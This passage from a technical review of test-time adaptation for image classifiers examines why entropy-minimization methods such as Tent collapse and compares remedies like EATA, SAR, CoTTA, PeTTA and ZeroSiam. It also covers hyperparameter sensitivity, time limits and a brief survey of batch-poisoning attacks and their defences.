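Before running Tent, an experimenter has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and which weights to update. The natural way to compare settings is to measure accuracy, which requires labels for data like the test data. A user doesn't have these labels and usually doesn't know what kind of shift to expect. Boudiaf and colleagues point out that tuning hyperparameters for each test condition defeats the purpose of test-time adaptation.

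Researchers measured how much Tent depends on tuning. They built 12 validation scenarios from ordinary and corrupted ImageNet pictures, with balanced or unbalanced classes, in shuffled or ordered streams. They then tuned Tent for one scenario and ran it in all the others. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 points below that of the unadapted network. Accuracy was most sensitive to the choice of settings on ordered and unbalanced streams.

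Next they took each method's setting with the best average over the 12 scenarios and used it on seven new test scenarios. The unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 52.1%, pseudo-labels and SHOT gained at most 0.1 points, and Tent fell to 49.7%. The test set was harsher than the benchmarks that made these methods known, since three of the seven streams were ordered. But on this evidence, a user who could not predict the conditions would have gained little or nothing from any of them.

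The settings did not carry over between networks either. When Boudiaf and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 with another public release of the same architecture, trained in nearly the same way, accuracy without adaptation rose slightly to 53.4%, while Tent's accuracy fell to 28.5%. On a vision transformer, Tent scored 54.0%, against 67.7% without adaptation. LAME, which has little to tune, gained about 4 points on each network. Boudiaf and colleagues suspected that giving LAME more hyperparameters would improve its best results but make it less reliable across scenarios.

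Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation*, a benchmark of ten methods. They call model selection "exceedingly difficult" because of online batch dependency: each update changes the network that processes the next batch, so a setting that looks good on the first few batches can still ruin results on later ones. They also found that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality and properties of the pretrained network.

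Finally, they found that none of the methods coped with every common type of shift, even when they tuned each one with information that no user would have. Better tuning alone therefore cannot make any of these methods handle all of the shifts.

### Streams that do not wait

The usual tests also give every method unlimited time. The next batch arrives only when the method has finished with the last one, so a slow method adapts to as many images as a fast one. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, replaced this with a stream that runs at a constant speed. If the stream delivers $r$ images a second and method $g$ can process $R(g)$, the method adapts only to one batch in every

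$$C(g) = \left\lceil \frac{r}{R(g)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. While the method is busy, the most recently adapted version of the network classifies the batches that arrive. Alfarra and colleagues set the speed of the stream to match that of an unadapted network. At that speed, recomputing the statistics keeps up with every batch, Tent adapts to one batch in 3 and MEMO to one in 54. Because MEMO discards its changes after each image, the unadapted network in effect makes the other 53 predictions.

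The table gives the average error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Alfarra and colleagues restored the trained weights before each new corruption.

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| New statistics on each batch | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| SHOT (2020) | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent (2020) | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| CoTTA (2022) | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| SAR (2023) | 56.2 | 63.4 |

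SAR has the lowest error in the table when the stream waits for each method to finish adapting, 3.7 points below SHOT, but SHOT leads SAR by 4.3 points when data arrives at a constant speed. At that speed, CoTTA, which processes several altered copies of each image, is only half a point better than recomputing normalization statistics without a gradient step. SHOT improved slightly when it had fewer batches to learn from, which suggests that some of its updates were harmful.

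There was still some progress after 2020. EATA, from 2022, saves time by not adapting on images whose predictions look unreliable or redundant. It had the lowest error, 52.0%, when the stream paused for each method to finish adapting. When images arrived at constant speed, it beat SHOT on all three noise corruptions, all four blurs, and on snow, frost and fog.

The size of the penalty depends on how fast the data arrive. Niu and colleagues' timings work out to 0.002 seconds per image for Tent, 0.07 for rotation training and 1.1 for MEMO. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, Tent would keep up, rotation training would adapt to every third picture and MEMO to every 34th. A stream as fast as the unadapted network would penalize slow methods more. Even with the camera, Tent would have to wait about two seconds to fill a batch of 64, which is too long for a car that needs to brake.

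A method's speed also depends on the network and the data. Niu and colleagues timed SAR at 115 seconds for 50,000 images, barely more than Tent. SAR skipped about three quarters of the updates in that test, which used noisy images and a group-normalized network. When Alfarra and colleagues tested SAR on a batch-normalized network, the time limit reduced its accuracy considerably more than Tent's.

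### Hostile images in the batch

Tent's answer for one image depends on the other images in the batch, which change the normalization statistics, and on earlier images, which change the weights. Anyone who can submit images can therefore affect the answers that other users receive.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that a small set of manipulated images among the test data can change the predictions for harmless ones. The harmless images are not altered, unlike the misread image in the more familiar attack, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. The paper explores two defences. One starts from a network trained on adversarial images, which is harder to mislead. The other estimates the normalization statistics robustly, so that a few unusual images cannot shift them far.

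The risk depends on what the attacker can know. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier work may have overstated the risk by assuming too much, such as full knowledge of the model or access to other people's images. After reviewing which assumptions are realistic, they found existing methods more robust than researchers had believed. They also designed a stronger attack that needs no access to harmless images, so the risk remains under their stricter assumptions.

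Group and layer normalization prevent one test image from affecting the prediction on another through normalization statistics, because they compute those statistics separately for each image. An image can still affect later predictions through the weights if the model carries its changes over from one input to the next. A method such as MEMO, which adapts to one image and then restores the trained weights, prevents both effects, provided it takes its normalization statistics only from that image and the training data. However, adapting to each image separately is slow, so MEMO misses most of its updates on a fast stream.

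## Why confidence-based adaptation collapses

Entropy minimization can turn a correct answer into a wrong one within two steps. Suppose a classifier gives three pictures log-odds of 1, 1 and −0.5 for cat over dog. The first two show cats and the third shows a dog, so all three answers are correct. As in the earlier examples, adaptation changes only a shift $b$, which the classifier adds to every score. A gradient step of size 1 on the summed entropy moves $b$ by the sum of $z\,p(1-p)$ over the pictures, where $z$ is a picture's current log-odds and $p$ is its probability of being a cat. Each cat contributes 0.197 and the dog −0.118, so $b$ rises from 0 to 0.28. The second step raises it to 0.66. The dog's log-odds are now 0.16, so the classifier calls it a cat.

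| Steps taken | Shift $b$ | Log-odds of the dog picture | Summed entropy (bits) | Summed loss on the correct labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 2.64 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.22 | 2.51 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 2.27 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 1.86 |

Entropy falls at every step. The loss on the correct labels, which a user without labels can't compute, falls slightly at first and then rises. Once the dog has crossed the decision boundary, minimizing its entropy raises $b$, as it does for the cats. With no example left to lower $b$, it keeps growing, ever more slowly, while the entropy approaches zero.

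If the third picture had shown a cat, the same steps would have corrected a mistake, and the entropy column would be the same. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states the general version as a lemma. Because $H(p) = H(1-p)$, two classifiers that are equally confident but disagree about some of the pictures have the same entropy.

After the second step all three pictures have the same top class, and from there low entropy forces their predictions together. With two classes, a prediction's entropy in bits is at least $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the favoured class. If every picture in a batch favours the same class, that class's average probability is therefore at least $1 - L/2$, where $L$ is the mean entropy, so it approaches 1 as $L$ approaches 0. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on models that match images with text, proves a similar bound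 for batches in which every image ranks the same class first. It adds that this condition sustains itself, because the entropy gradient raises each image's top score the most.

The example doesn't explain why Tent often improves a network for thousands of images before ruining it, or why it ruins some networks but not others. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Noisy images with large gradients

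Niu, Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in individual images. They ran Tent on the group-normalized ResNet-50 with shuffled images under Gaussian noise, and recorded the predicted classes and the overall size of the gradient. At severity 3 the gradient stayed stable and the network kept working. At severity 5 the gradient suddenly grew as the network began giving every image the same label, then fell almost to zero. They concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients, which disturb the weights and lead to collapse.

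The gradient of entropy is small when predictions are confident. A collapsed network is confident about every image, so its gradient falls to near zero, and the gradient that remains makes it even more confident.

The harmful images are hard to identify. Skipping high-entropy predictions removes many of the images with large gradients, but some images with confident predictions had large gradients too. A limit on gradient size would need a different value for each network and type of corruption, because typical sizes differ.

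The weak point of this explanation is timing, because the gradient grows just as the collapse begins and its growth could be a symptom of the collapse. When a network is changing its answers for many images at once, many predictions are in the range where the push is strong. Two years later, much of the same team described the same experiment differently in *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They report that the gradient increases continually before the collapse, and take this as a sign that damage accumulates.

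Ignoring uncertain images also doesn't prevent collapse in the long run. ETA ignores them and still collapsed on Continually Changing Corruptions. In the three-picture example, no gradient is unusually large.

### Growing weights in a toy model

Press, Schneider and colleagues, who built that benchmark, also constructed a model small enough to plot. It classifies points on a plane, drawn from two clouds, one per class, using a batch normalization layer followed by a linear layer. They trained it on clean points, then simulated a distribution shift by rotating the points by 20 degrees and adding random noise, most of it roughly at right angles to the line between the two classes. Tent then adapted the normalization layer's two scales for 60,000 steps, using all 300,000 points at every step.

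Two versions of the experiment differed only in the strength of the noise. Accuracy rose in both, but it stayed high with the weaker noise and later collapsed with the stronger noise, even though the model is linear and has just two adaptable weights.

The two scales set the weight of each coordinate, and so the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. At first the gradient steps turn this direction so that it separates the rotated classes better. But entropy falls as the log-odds grow in magnitude, whatever their sign or source. Suppose the class centres lie 1 unit to either side of the middle, while noise in another direction typically shifts a point 4 units either way. A classifier that uses the noise direction gets log-odds about four times as large, even though that direction contains no information about the class. In the run with stronger noise, the steps passed through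 the accurate direction and continued towards the noise.

The adapted weights also grow throughout, since larger weights multiply all the log-odds and make every prediction more confident. Press, Schneider and colleagues found the same growth in a real network, a ResNet-50 running ETA on the medium setting of their benchmark. The weights grew in all layers and kept growing long after the collapse. Early in the run, however, accuracy collapsed well before the growth became visible. A penalty on large weights would therefore take effect too late, and they concluded that it isn't enough to avoid collapse.

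The toy model explains the rise and fall of accuracy, but not the collapse onto a single class that Niu, Wu and colleagues saw. Its data are centred and its classifier has no shift, so any dividing line runs through the middle and leaves half the points on each side. The classifier therefore still predicts both classes equally often as it loses accuracy. The model also cannot predict which real corruptions act like the stronger noise, so we can match Tent's stability over 100 million CIFAR-10-C images to the version with weaker noise only after seeing the result.

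### Wrong labels that move the class averages

Other researchers traced collapse to errors that cause further errors. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), who introduced PeTTA in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, studied conditions that return, as day and night do for a surveillance camera. They ran several methods through the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times. RoTTA, which trains on its own predicted labels and keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images, misclassified 24.6% of the images on the first pass and 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network.

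To explain the decline, they analysed a classifier with two classes and a single feature $x$, whose true class means are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier stores an estimate of each mean. It assigns every new point to the more likely class, treats the result as the true label, and moves that class's estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the points it has just assigned:

$$\hat{\mu}_y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mu}_y + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{y} = y]$$

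To imitate a difficult stream, they relabelled some class 1 points as class 0. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of the points labelled 0 at step $t$ that really belong to class 1. These points pull the estimate for class 0 towards $\mu_1$. If $d_t$ is the remaining distance between the expected estimate and $\mu_1$, and $p_0$ is the true share of class 0, their theorem states that

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0 \left( |\mu_0 - \mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t} \right)$$

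The right-hand side is negative, and the estimate must move closer to the wrong class, whenever $\epsilon_t > 1 - d_{t-1}/|\mu_0 - \mu_1|$.

In their simulation, two equally common classes had means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1. The estimated mean of class 0 starts at a distance of 2 from the mean of class 1, and at that distance any error moves it. Once the distance has shrunk to 1.8, the condition requires more than 10% errors, and at 1.5 it requires more than 25%. A constant error rate of 10% therefore guarantees a drift of only 0.2. Collapse needs errors that keep increasing, and the drift itself causes them. As the estimate for class 0 moves towards class 1, the boundary between the classes moves too, and more class 1 points are labelled 0.

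The process ends when $\epsilon_t$ reaches the true share of class 1 and every point gets the label 0. The remaining cluster then has the mean and variance of the whole data set, which are 1 and 2 in this example. This happened in the simulation when Hoang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the correctly labelled class 1 points at every step. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

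Two results on real images agree with the theory. First, the theory predicts that the drift speeds up as errors become more frequent. Over ten passes through ImageNet-C, the error of a method called TRIBE rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, still below the unadapted network's 82.0%. Two passes later it was 96.5%. Second, the theory predicts that classes that lie close together merge first. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane". The classes that merged tended to be those with the most similar features in the original network.

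However, Hoang and colleagues' theory assumes that the first errors are already present, though they argue that severe shifts and batches with few classes produce such errors in practice. The theory also assumes that the mix of classes never changes. Because it describes a method that trains on pseudo-labels, it applies to entropy minimization only by analogy.

### Towards the training clusters, then away from them

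Wang and colleagues justified Tent by pointing out that confident predictions are more often correct. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested whether the correct predictions drive the improvement. They took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, adapted a network on one part of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. With all adaptation images included, accuracy rose by 12.4 points. They then removed the 45% of adaptation images that the network had classified correctly at the start, and accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, although Tent was now training only on images the network had got wrong. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's ten most probable classes, the gain was 7.9 points.

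One explanation concerns the network's features, the numbers it computes for an image just before the final classification. Entropy minimization pulls images with similar features into tighter groups, which are easier to classify even if the network's first guess was wrong for many of the images in them.

They tracked two quantities while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on many corrupted data sets, using images from 16 broad classes. The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the feature clusters are. The second quantity, which they call shift distance, pairs each cluster with a class of clean ImageNet images and measures the distance between their centres.

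The groups became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy rose, they stayed about as close to the clean class centres as before, or moved closer. While it fell, they moved away from those centres, and the data sets with the largest movement tended to lose the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). The last layer of the network doesn't change during adaptation, so it misclassifies groups that have moved to places they never occupied in training.

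This explains how the same loss can help and then harm, but not why the groups start to move away. Growing weights are one possible cause, since larger scales would push all features outwards, but Press, Schneider and colleagues saw this growth only after the collapse. The theory also doesn't predict how many steps pass before accuracy starts to fall, which varies between data sets.

### Class bias before the first update

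Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that the failure begins before any adaptation. A distribution shift can push the features of one class across the decision boundary into the region of another. The network then predicts the second class too often, which they call prediction bias. They compared the predictions of a group-normalized ResNet-50 before and after entropy minimization on corrupted ImageNet images and on microscope images of breast tissue. For the tissue, the network had learned to recognize tumours in images from one hospital and was tested on images from two others, which used different scanners and stains.

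| Test images | Class | True share (%) | Predicted share before (%) | Predicted share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

The unadapted network already classified a quarter of the foggy images as geysers, and after entropy minimization it classified nearly all of them that way. Fog probably looks enough like steam to shift the features of many images toward the geyser class. Niu, Wu and colleagues had also seen Tent fail on fog with the same kind of network.

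Tent updates only the normalization layers, so the decision boundary stays fixed. Images with similar features receive similar pushes, so they move as a group. In one failed run, more than half of the tumour images had crossed into the region for normal tissue. Entropy minimization drew the mixture together on the normal side, which added to the bias at the next step. In the example with three pictures, the two cat pictures had the same effect on the dog picture.

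Nielen and colleagues call the bias the root cause of collapse. Part of their evidence is that giving each predicted class equal weight in the loss prevented collapse in their tests, and an intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But bias doesn't always grow. At hospital 4, entropy minimization reduced the predicted share from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true share. The critical level could lie anywhere between 62.8% and 85%, and it may depend on the data. Collapse also doesn't require initial bias. In the three-picture example, every answer was right at the start, but the batch held more cats than dogs.

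Niu, Chen and colleagues measured a similar bias inside the network, using the average feature vector of a batch. If a batch contains many classes, its average resembles none of them in particular, and a fair classifier should be undecided about it. Their measure, inequity, is

$$I = \ln K + \sum_{c=1}^{K} p'_c \ln p'_c$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p'_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ for the average feature vector. With two classes, inequity is 0 if the classifier gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.37 if it gives them 90% and 10%. A second measure, redundancy, sums the squared correlations between all pairs of features. It is high when many features carry the same information, which leaves the network fewer independent clues for telling classes apart.

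On Gaussian noise, inequity and redundancy were both higher for more severe noise even before adaptation. At severity 3, both stayed in a stable range. At severity 5, while Tent was still improving accuracy, inequity grew faster and faster and redundancy stayed level. Then the network collapsed and both rose sharply. On a vision transformer, redundancy fell at first.

In this experiment, the bias came before the correlated features. *CAMA* argues for the opposite order. When the features of different images become too similar, that alone concentrates the predictions on one class, and entropy minimization then amplifies the bias. The two findings may be compatible, because features that are similar across images differ from features that correlate with each other, and because the networks differ.

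### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In every account except the first, collapse builds on the network's own state. Entropy minimization sharpens whatever grouping the network currently has, so it helps if the groups roughly match the classes and does harm otherwise. This explains why collapse is more common under severe shifts, where the groups match the classes less well to begin with. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), collapse is also more common in weaker networks such as ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose lower accuracy makes the entropy gradients less reliable.

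Researchers disagree about when collapse starts. Nielen and colleagues consider a run at risk from the first step if the shift has already merged some classes. In the experiments of both Press teams, the network improves at first and fails only later. Differences in run length probably explain part of the disagreement. Nielen and colleagues list Gaussian noise at severity 3 as a stable case, and Niu, Wu and colleagues found no collapse there either. Yet Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use the same corruption and severity to illustrate how Tent, after many steps, moves the features far from the training clusters. The networks also normalize differently, which complicates the comparison, but "stable" may mean only that the run ended before it collapsed.

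Collapse probably happens in two ways. A severe shift can give the network a strong bias, which entropy minimization amplifies until the network collapses within a single corruption. Collapse can also happen more slowly, when a network that started out well drifts until its feature groups no longer fit the fixed last layer. The theory of Hoang and colleagues could describe the later stages of both, since it doesn't depend on what causes the first errors.

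Findings also conflict on which images matter. If a few noisy images caused collapse, leaving them out should prevent it. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that Tent's gains hardly depended on which images they left out, whether they chose them by correctness or by initial entropy. But they measured improvement over 1,000 steps at moderate severity, so their experiment shows what makes Tent work and gives little evidence about why it collapses.

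### Warnings before accuracy falls

The entropy loss gives no warning of collapse, as the three-picture example shows, and several other signals appear only afterwards. Weight growth is one of these. Niu, Wu and colleagues restore the trained weights when average entropy becomes extremely low, but entropy gets that low because the network has already collapsed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates a lower bound on the error rate without labels. To test it, the researchers made Tent collapse on mild noise by setting a learning rate of 0.1. Within a few steps the network gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised the alarm shortly afterwards, when the network had already output wrong predictions.

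Lopsided predictions are easier to monitor, but they are ambiguous without labels. Lim and colleagues found that this ambiguity matters less than one might expect, because accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold for a reset and false alarms became more frequent.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) offers a way around the ambiguity. Its method stores one feature vector per class and from time to time has the current model classify them all. It measures collapse as the largest share of these vectors assigned to any one class. With 1,000 classes, this share is 0.1% if every vector gets a different class and 25% if 250 vectors get the same one. Because the stored vectors always cover every class, a long run of similar images doesn't by itself raise the share. But the share rises only after classes have merged.

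Signals based on the features have a better chance of coming early. PeTTA compares the average features of each predicted class with their values in the original network:

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-D^2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the original features. If the average has moved by half a standard deviation, $\gamma$ is 0.22, and if it has moved by a full one, $\gamma$ is 0.63. Hoang and colleagues use $\gamma$ because the error rate in their theorem can't be computed without labels. The finding that features stay near the clean class centres while accuracy rises, and move away as it falls, supports this choice, but it doesn't show that the features move before accuracy falls. Computing $\gamma$ also requires some images from the original distribution, which many users don't have.

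Inequity is the one signal that rose early in a published run, while accuracy was still improving, and it can be computed without labels or training data. The evidence comes mainly from one type of corruption, with images in random order. If a batch contains only dogs, its average feature vector will resemble a dog's, and inequity will be high even in a healthy network.

Users can also estimate how accurate the network was on the new data before adaptation. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do this by adapting for 1,000 steps and counting how many of the first 1,000 images change their predicted class, giving more weight to images the network was confident about at the start. For example, 200 changed predictions of middling confidence give an estimated accuracy of about 47% for the trained ResNet-50. Over 23 data sets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. A low estimate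 suggests a higher risk of collapse, but getting it takes more steps than Tent takes in a standard test on one corruption.

The bias that Nielen and colleagues measured is the earliest possible warning, because it is present before the first update. A user can recognize it only by knowing roughly how common each class should be. A hospital that expects tumours in half of its samples would notice that the network calls 85% of the samples normal, and could decide not to adapt. The operator of a street camera has no expected class frequencies to compare with.

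## Remedies and what they cost

No known signal reliably predicts when a network will collapse, so most remedies run all the time, even when they aren't needed. Some restrict which images the network learns from. Others hold its weights near their trained values, change the loss, or restore the trained weights at intervals. Any of them can limit adaptation in a network that would have adapted well without them.

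### Choosing which images to learn from

EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, combines a filter with a penalty on changing the weights. The filter alone goes by the name ETA. It admits an image to the update only if the prediction passes two tests, which Press, Schneider and colleagues write as

$$H(y_t) < H_0 \quad \text{and} \quad |\cos(y_t, \bar{y}_{t-1})| < \epsilon$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $\bar{y}_{t-1}$ is the average of all earlier predictions. The cosine measures how similar the two lists are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions).

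The first test removes uncertain predictions, meaning those whose entropy $H$ is above a threshold $H_0$. For ImageNet, $H_0$ is $0.4 \ln 1000$, or about 2.76, which is the entropy of an even guess among 16 classes. Images that pass get a weight of $e^{H_0 - H}$, so a prediction with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6, and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets a weight of 1.3.

The second test discards predictions whose cosine similarity to the network's average prediction exceeds a limit $\epsilon$ of 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of 0.032 and passes. Once a single class's share of the average grows from 0.1% to only 0.16%, further confident predictions of that class fail. This counteracts strict collapse, but when a stream does contain mostly one class, the test discards correct predictions and the network adapts very little.

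Filters also let confident mistakes through. *ZeroSiam* measures how much this can matter by adapting five networks to severity-5 ImageNet-C images, one image at a time, using only the images that each network originally got wrong. Accuracy on all the images averaged 29.0% without adaptation. EATA reached 33.5%, compared with 36.0% when it could learn from every image. DeYO, a later method that also selects images, dropped from 44.0% to 29.8%, and did worse than no adaptation in 12 of 20 combinations of network and corruption group. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found that Tent barely needs the correctly classified images, but they tested it at moderate severity and for 1,000 steps. The correct images evidently matter more under severe corruption.

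### Looking for flat regions

SAR, from 2023, combines an entropy threshold with a different kind of gradient step. Niu, Wu and colleagues wanted the network to settle where entropy stays low even if the weights change a little, so that a bad update from a noisy image does less damage. The step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla H\!\left(\theta + \rho \, \frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla H(\theta) \rVert}\right)$$

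SAR moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

If the cat-and-dog classifier's log-odds are its only weight and $\rho$ is 0.5, a 95% prediction gets a push of 0.175, compared with 0.136 under ordinary entropy minimization. At 70%, the push falls from 0.178 to 0.084. At 57%, it reverses, making the prediction less certain. Ordinary entropy minimization would make all three predictions more certain, even the 57% one, which is little better than a guess.

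SAR's extra gradient takes time. *ZeroSiam* reports that a vision transformer took 193 seconds to process 50,000 noisy images with Tent, 197 with EATA and 382 with SAR. SAR comes close to Tent's speed only when it skips most of its updates. SAR also doesn't always prevent harm. On a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions, it lowered the accuracy of a small Swin transformer from 31.3% to 25.9%.

### Pulling the weights back

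The other half of EATA is a penalty added to the entropy loss:

$$\beta \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The penalty grows as each weight $\theta_i$ moves away from its trained value $\theta_{0,i}$. The factor $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, is the average squared gradient for that weight on a sample of images. It is large for weights where a small change would greatly alter the predictions. The decay term in dynamic evaluation uses a similar idea.

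If the entropy loss keeps pushing a weight in one direction with a constant gradient $g$, the weight settles at a distance of $g / (2 \beta F_i)$ from its trained value, where the penalty's gradient cancels $g$. The penalty therefore bounds the drift but does not prevent it, and doubling $\beta$ halves the distance. Whether the network still works at that distance depends on the network. The same setting protected a ResNet-50 but failed on a vision transformer.

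### Averaged teachers and fixed teachers

CoTTA, also from 2022, uses two copies of the network. The student takes the gradient steps. Its training targets are the predictions of the teacher, whose weights follow the student's slowly:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta \, \theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta) \, \theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, each student state contributes only a thousandth of the teacher's weights, so a single bad step hardly changes the targets. CoTTA also returns a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their trained values at every step. Each weight therefore goes 1,000 steps between restorations on average. Because different weights return at different times, the student is always a mixture of trained and adapted values.

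Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out a weakness in the averaging. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta^n \theta_0 + (1-\beta) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta^{\,n-i} \, \theta^{\text{student}}_i$$

The trained weights $\theta_0$ make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. From then on the teacher is an average of recent students. Their errors enter the training targets it produces, which makes later students worse and, in turn, the teacher.

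Their remedy is to set $\beta$ to 1, so that the teacher never changes, and to take the final predictions from the student. To isolate the effect, they kept only the loss from each of two methods, CoTTA and AdaContrast. CoTTA's consistency loss makes the student match the teacher's prediction on an altered copy of the image. AdaContrast's contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50.

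| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | Continually Changing Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The averaged teacher's accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass. Shorter tests had made it look safe because the choice of teacher hardly matters on a single pass.

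According to Sójka and colleagues, the student can learn from a teacher that never improves because the two networks see different altered copies of the same picture, and the student has to give a stable answer across them. The teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's mistakes never change its weights. In most of their tests, the student ended up more accurate than the teacher.

They then put fixed teachers into four complete methods and tested them on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original versions fell at least a point below the unadapted network in 21 of the 40 cases, and the fixed-teacher versions in 3. Fixing the teacher hurt most where averaging had worked best. On 20 passes through ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8%, the best result of any method, and the fixed teacher cut this to 35.4%. CoTTA might not have kept its lead, because with each pass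 it misclassified more of the images that the unadapted network had classified correctly. In a separate test, a teacher that averaged ten times more slowly did better than the fixed one over 20 passes and far worse by the end of 100.

The results on Continually Changing Corruptions are weaker. The fixed teacher prevented collapse, but with batches of 64, the four methods that used it scored between 16.3% and 26.3%, less than the 27.3% from recomputing the normalization statistics without any gradient step. The fixed teacher was more useful with batches of ten images, where AdaContrast with a fixed teacher averaged 48.8% over the five streams, compared with 47.6% for EATA and 42.1% for the recomputed statistics.

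### Tightening the anchor as the network drifts

PeTTA, by Hoang and colleagues, uses $\gamma$, its measure of how far the features have drifted, to adjust the strength of its anchor during the run. It averages $\gamma$ over the classes in the current batch and uses the result $\bar{\gamma}$ in two places:

$$\lambda_t = \bar{\gamma} \, \lambda_0, \qquad \alpha_t = (1 - \bar{\gamma}) \, \alpha_0$$

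Here $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the student's weights mixed into the teacher's at each step. When the class averages have moved by half a standard deviation, $\lambda_t$ is at 22% of its maximum and $\alpha_t$ is at 78%. When they have moved by one standard deviation, $\lambda_t$ is at 63% and $\alpha_t$ is at 37%.

In tests by Sójka and colleagues, PeTTA reached 83.7% accuracy on 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network and 61.6% for EATA. On ImageNet data it is stable but learns slowly. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, and the unadapted network got 3.1% right on this stream. PeTTA scored 11.9% on the first pass and 12.4% on the last, while ETA, which has no anchor, rose from 30.6% to 35.8%.

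### A loss that resists the one-class solution

Filters and anchors leave the loss itself unchanged, so giving every image the same confident answer still minimizes it. *ZeroSiam* changes the loss so that this answer carries a cost. The method inserts a small linear layer between the network's features and its final classifier, and computes two predictions for each image. One, $p^o$, goes through the new layer and the other, $p^r$, bypasses it. The loss is

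$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The gradient step treats $p^r$ as a fixed target. The new layer starts out passing the features through unchanged, so at first the two predictions are identical.

If $p^r$ gives "cat" a probability of 70% for an image, minimizing entropy alone would push the probability under $p^o$ to 100%. With the second term, a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total loss is lowest when that probability is about 82%.

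This works against collapse because raising one class's score for every image is a simple change that a single linear layer can learn quickly. The prediction that goes through the layer therefore collapses first, the gap between the two predictions widens, and the second term counteracts the collapse. In the experiments, the layer moved further from its starting point when the stream was more unbalanced. Even a random layer with fixed weights helped. On a vision transformer with images in class order, it reached 60.7%, compared with 47.3% for Tent and 64.1% for the learned layer.

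Across five networks with images in class order, the method averaged 52.9% accuracy, compared with 29.0% without adaptation, 38.8% for SAR and 40.7% for EATA. It took 193 seconds, the same as Tent. On the stream of 15 mixed corruptions, its lead over EATA was small, at 44.2% to 42.9%, and EATA did better on the Swin transformer. That stream is a tenth as long as a run of Continually Changing Corruptions. The paper proves that entropy stays above a positive lower bound under certain assumptions. But $p^r$ depends on the same features as $p^o$ and changes with them, so both predictions could conceivably drift slowly together, and testing for this would require a much longer stream.

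### Starting again every 1,000 steps

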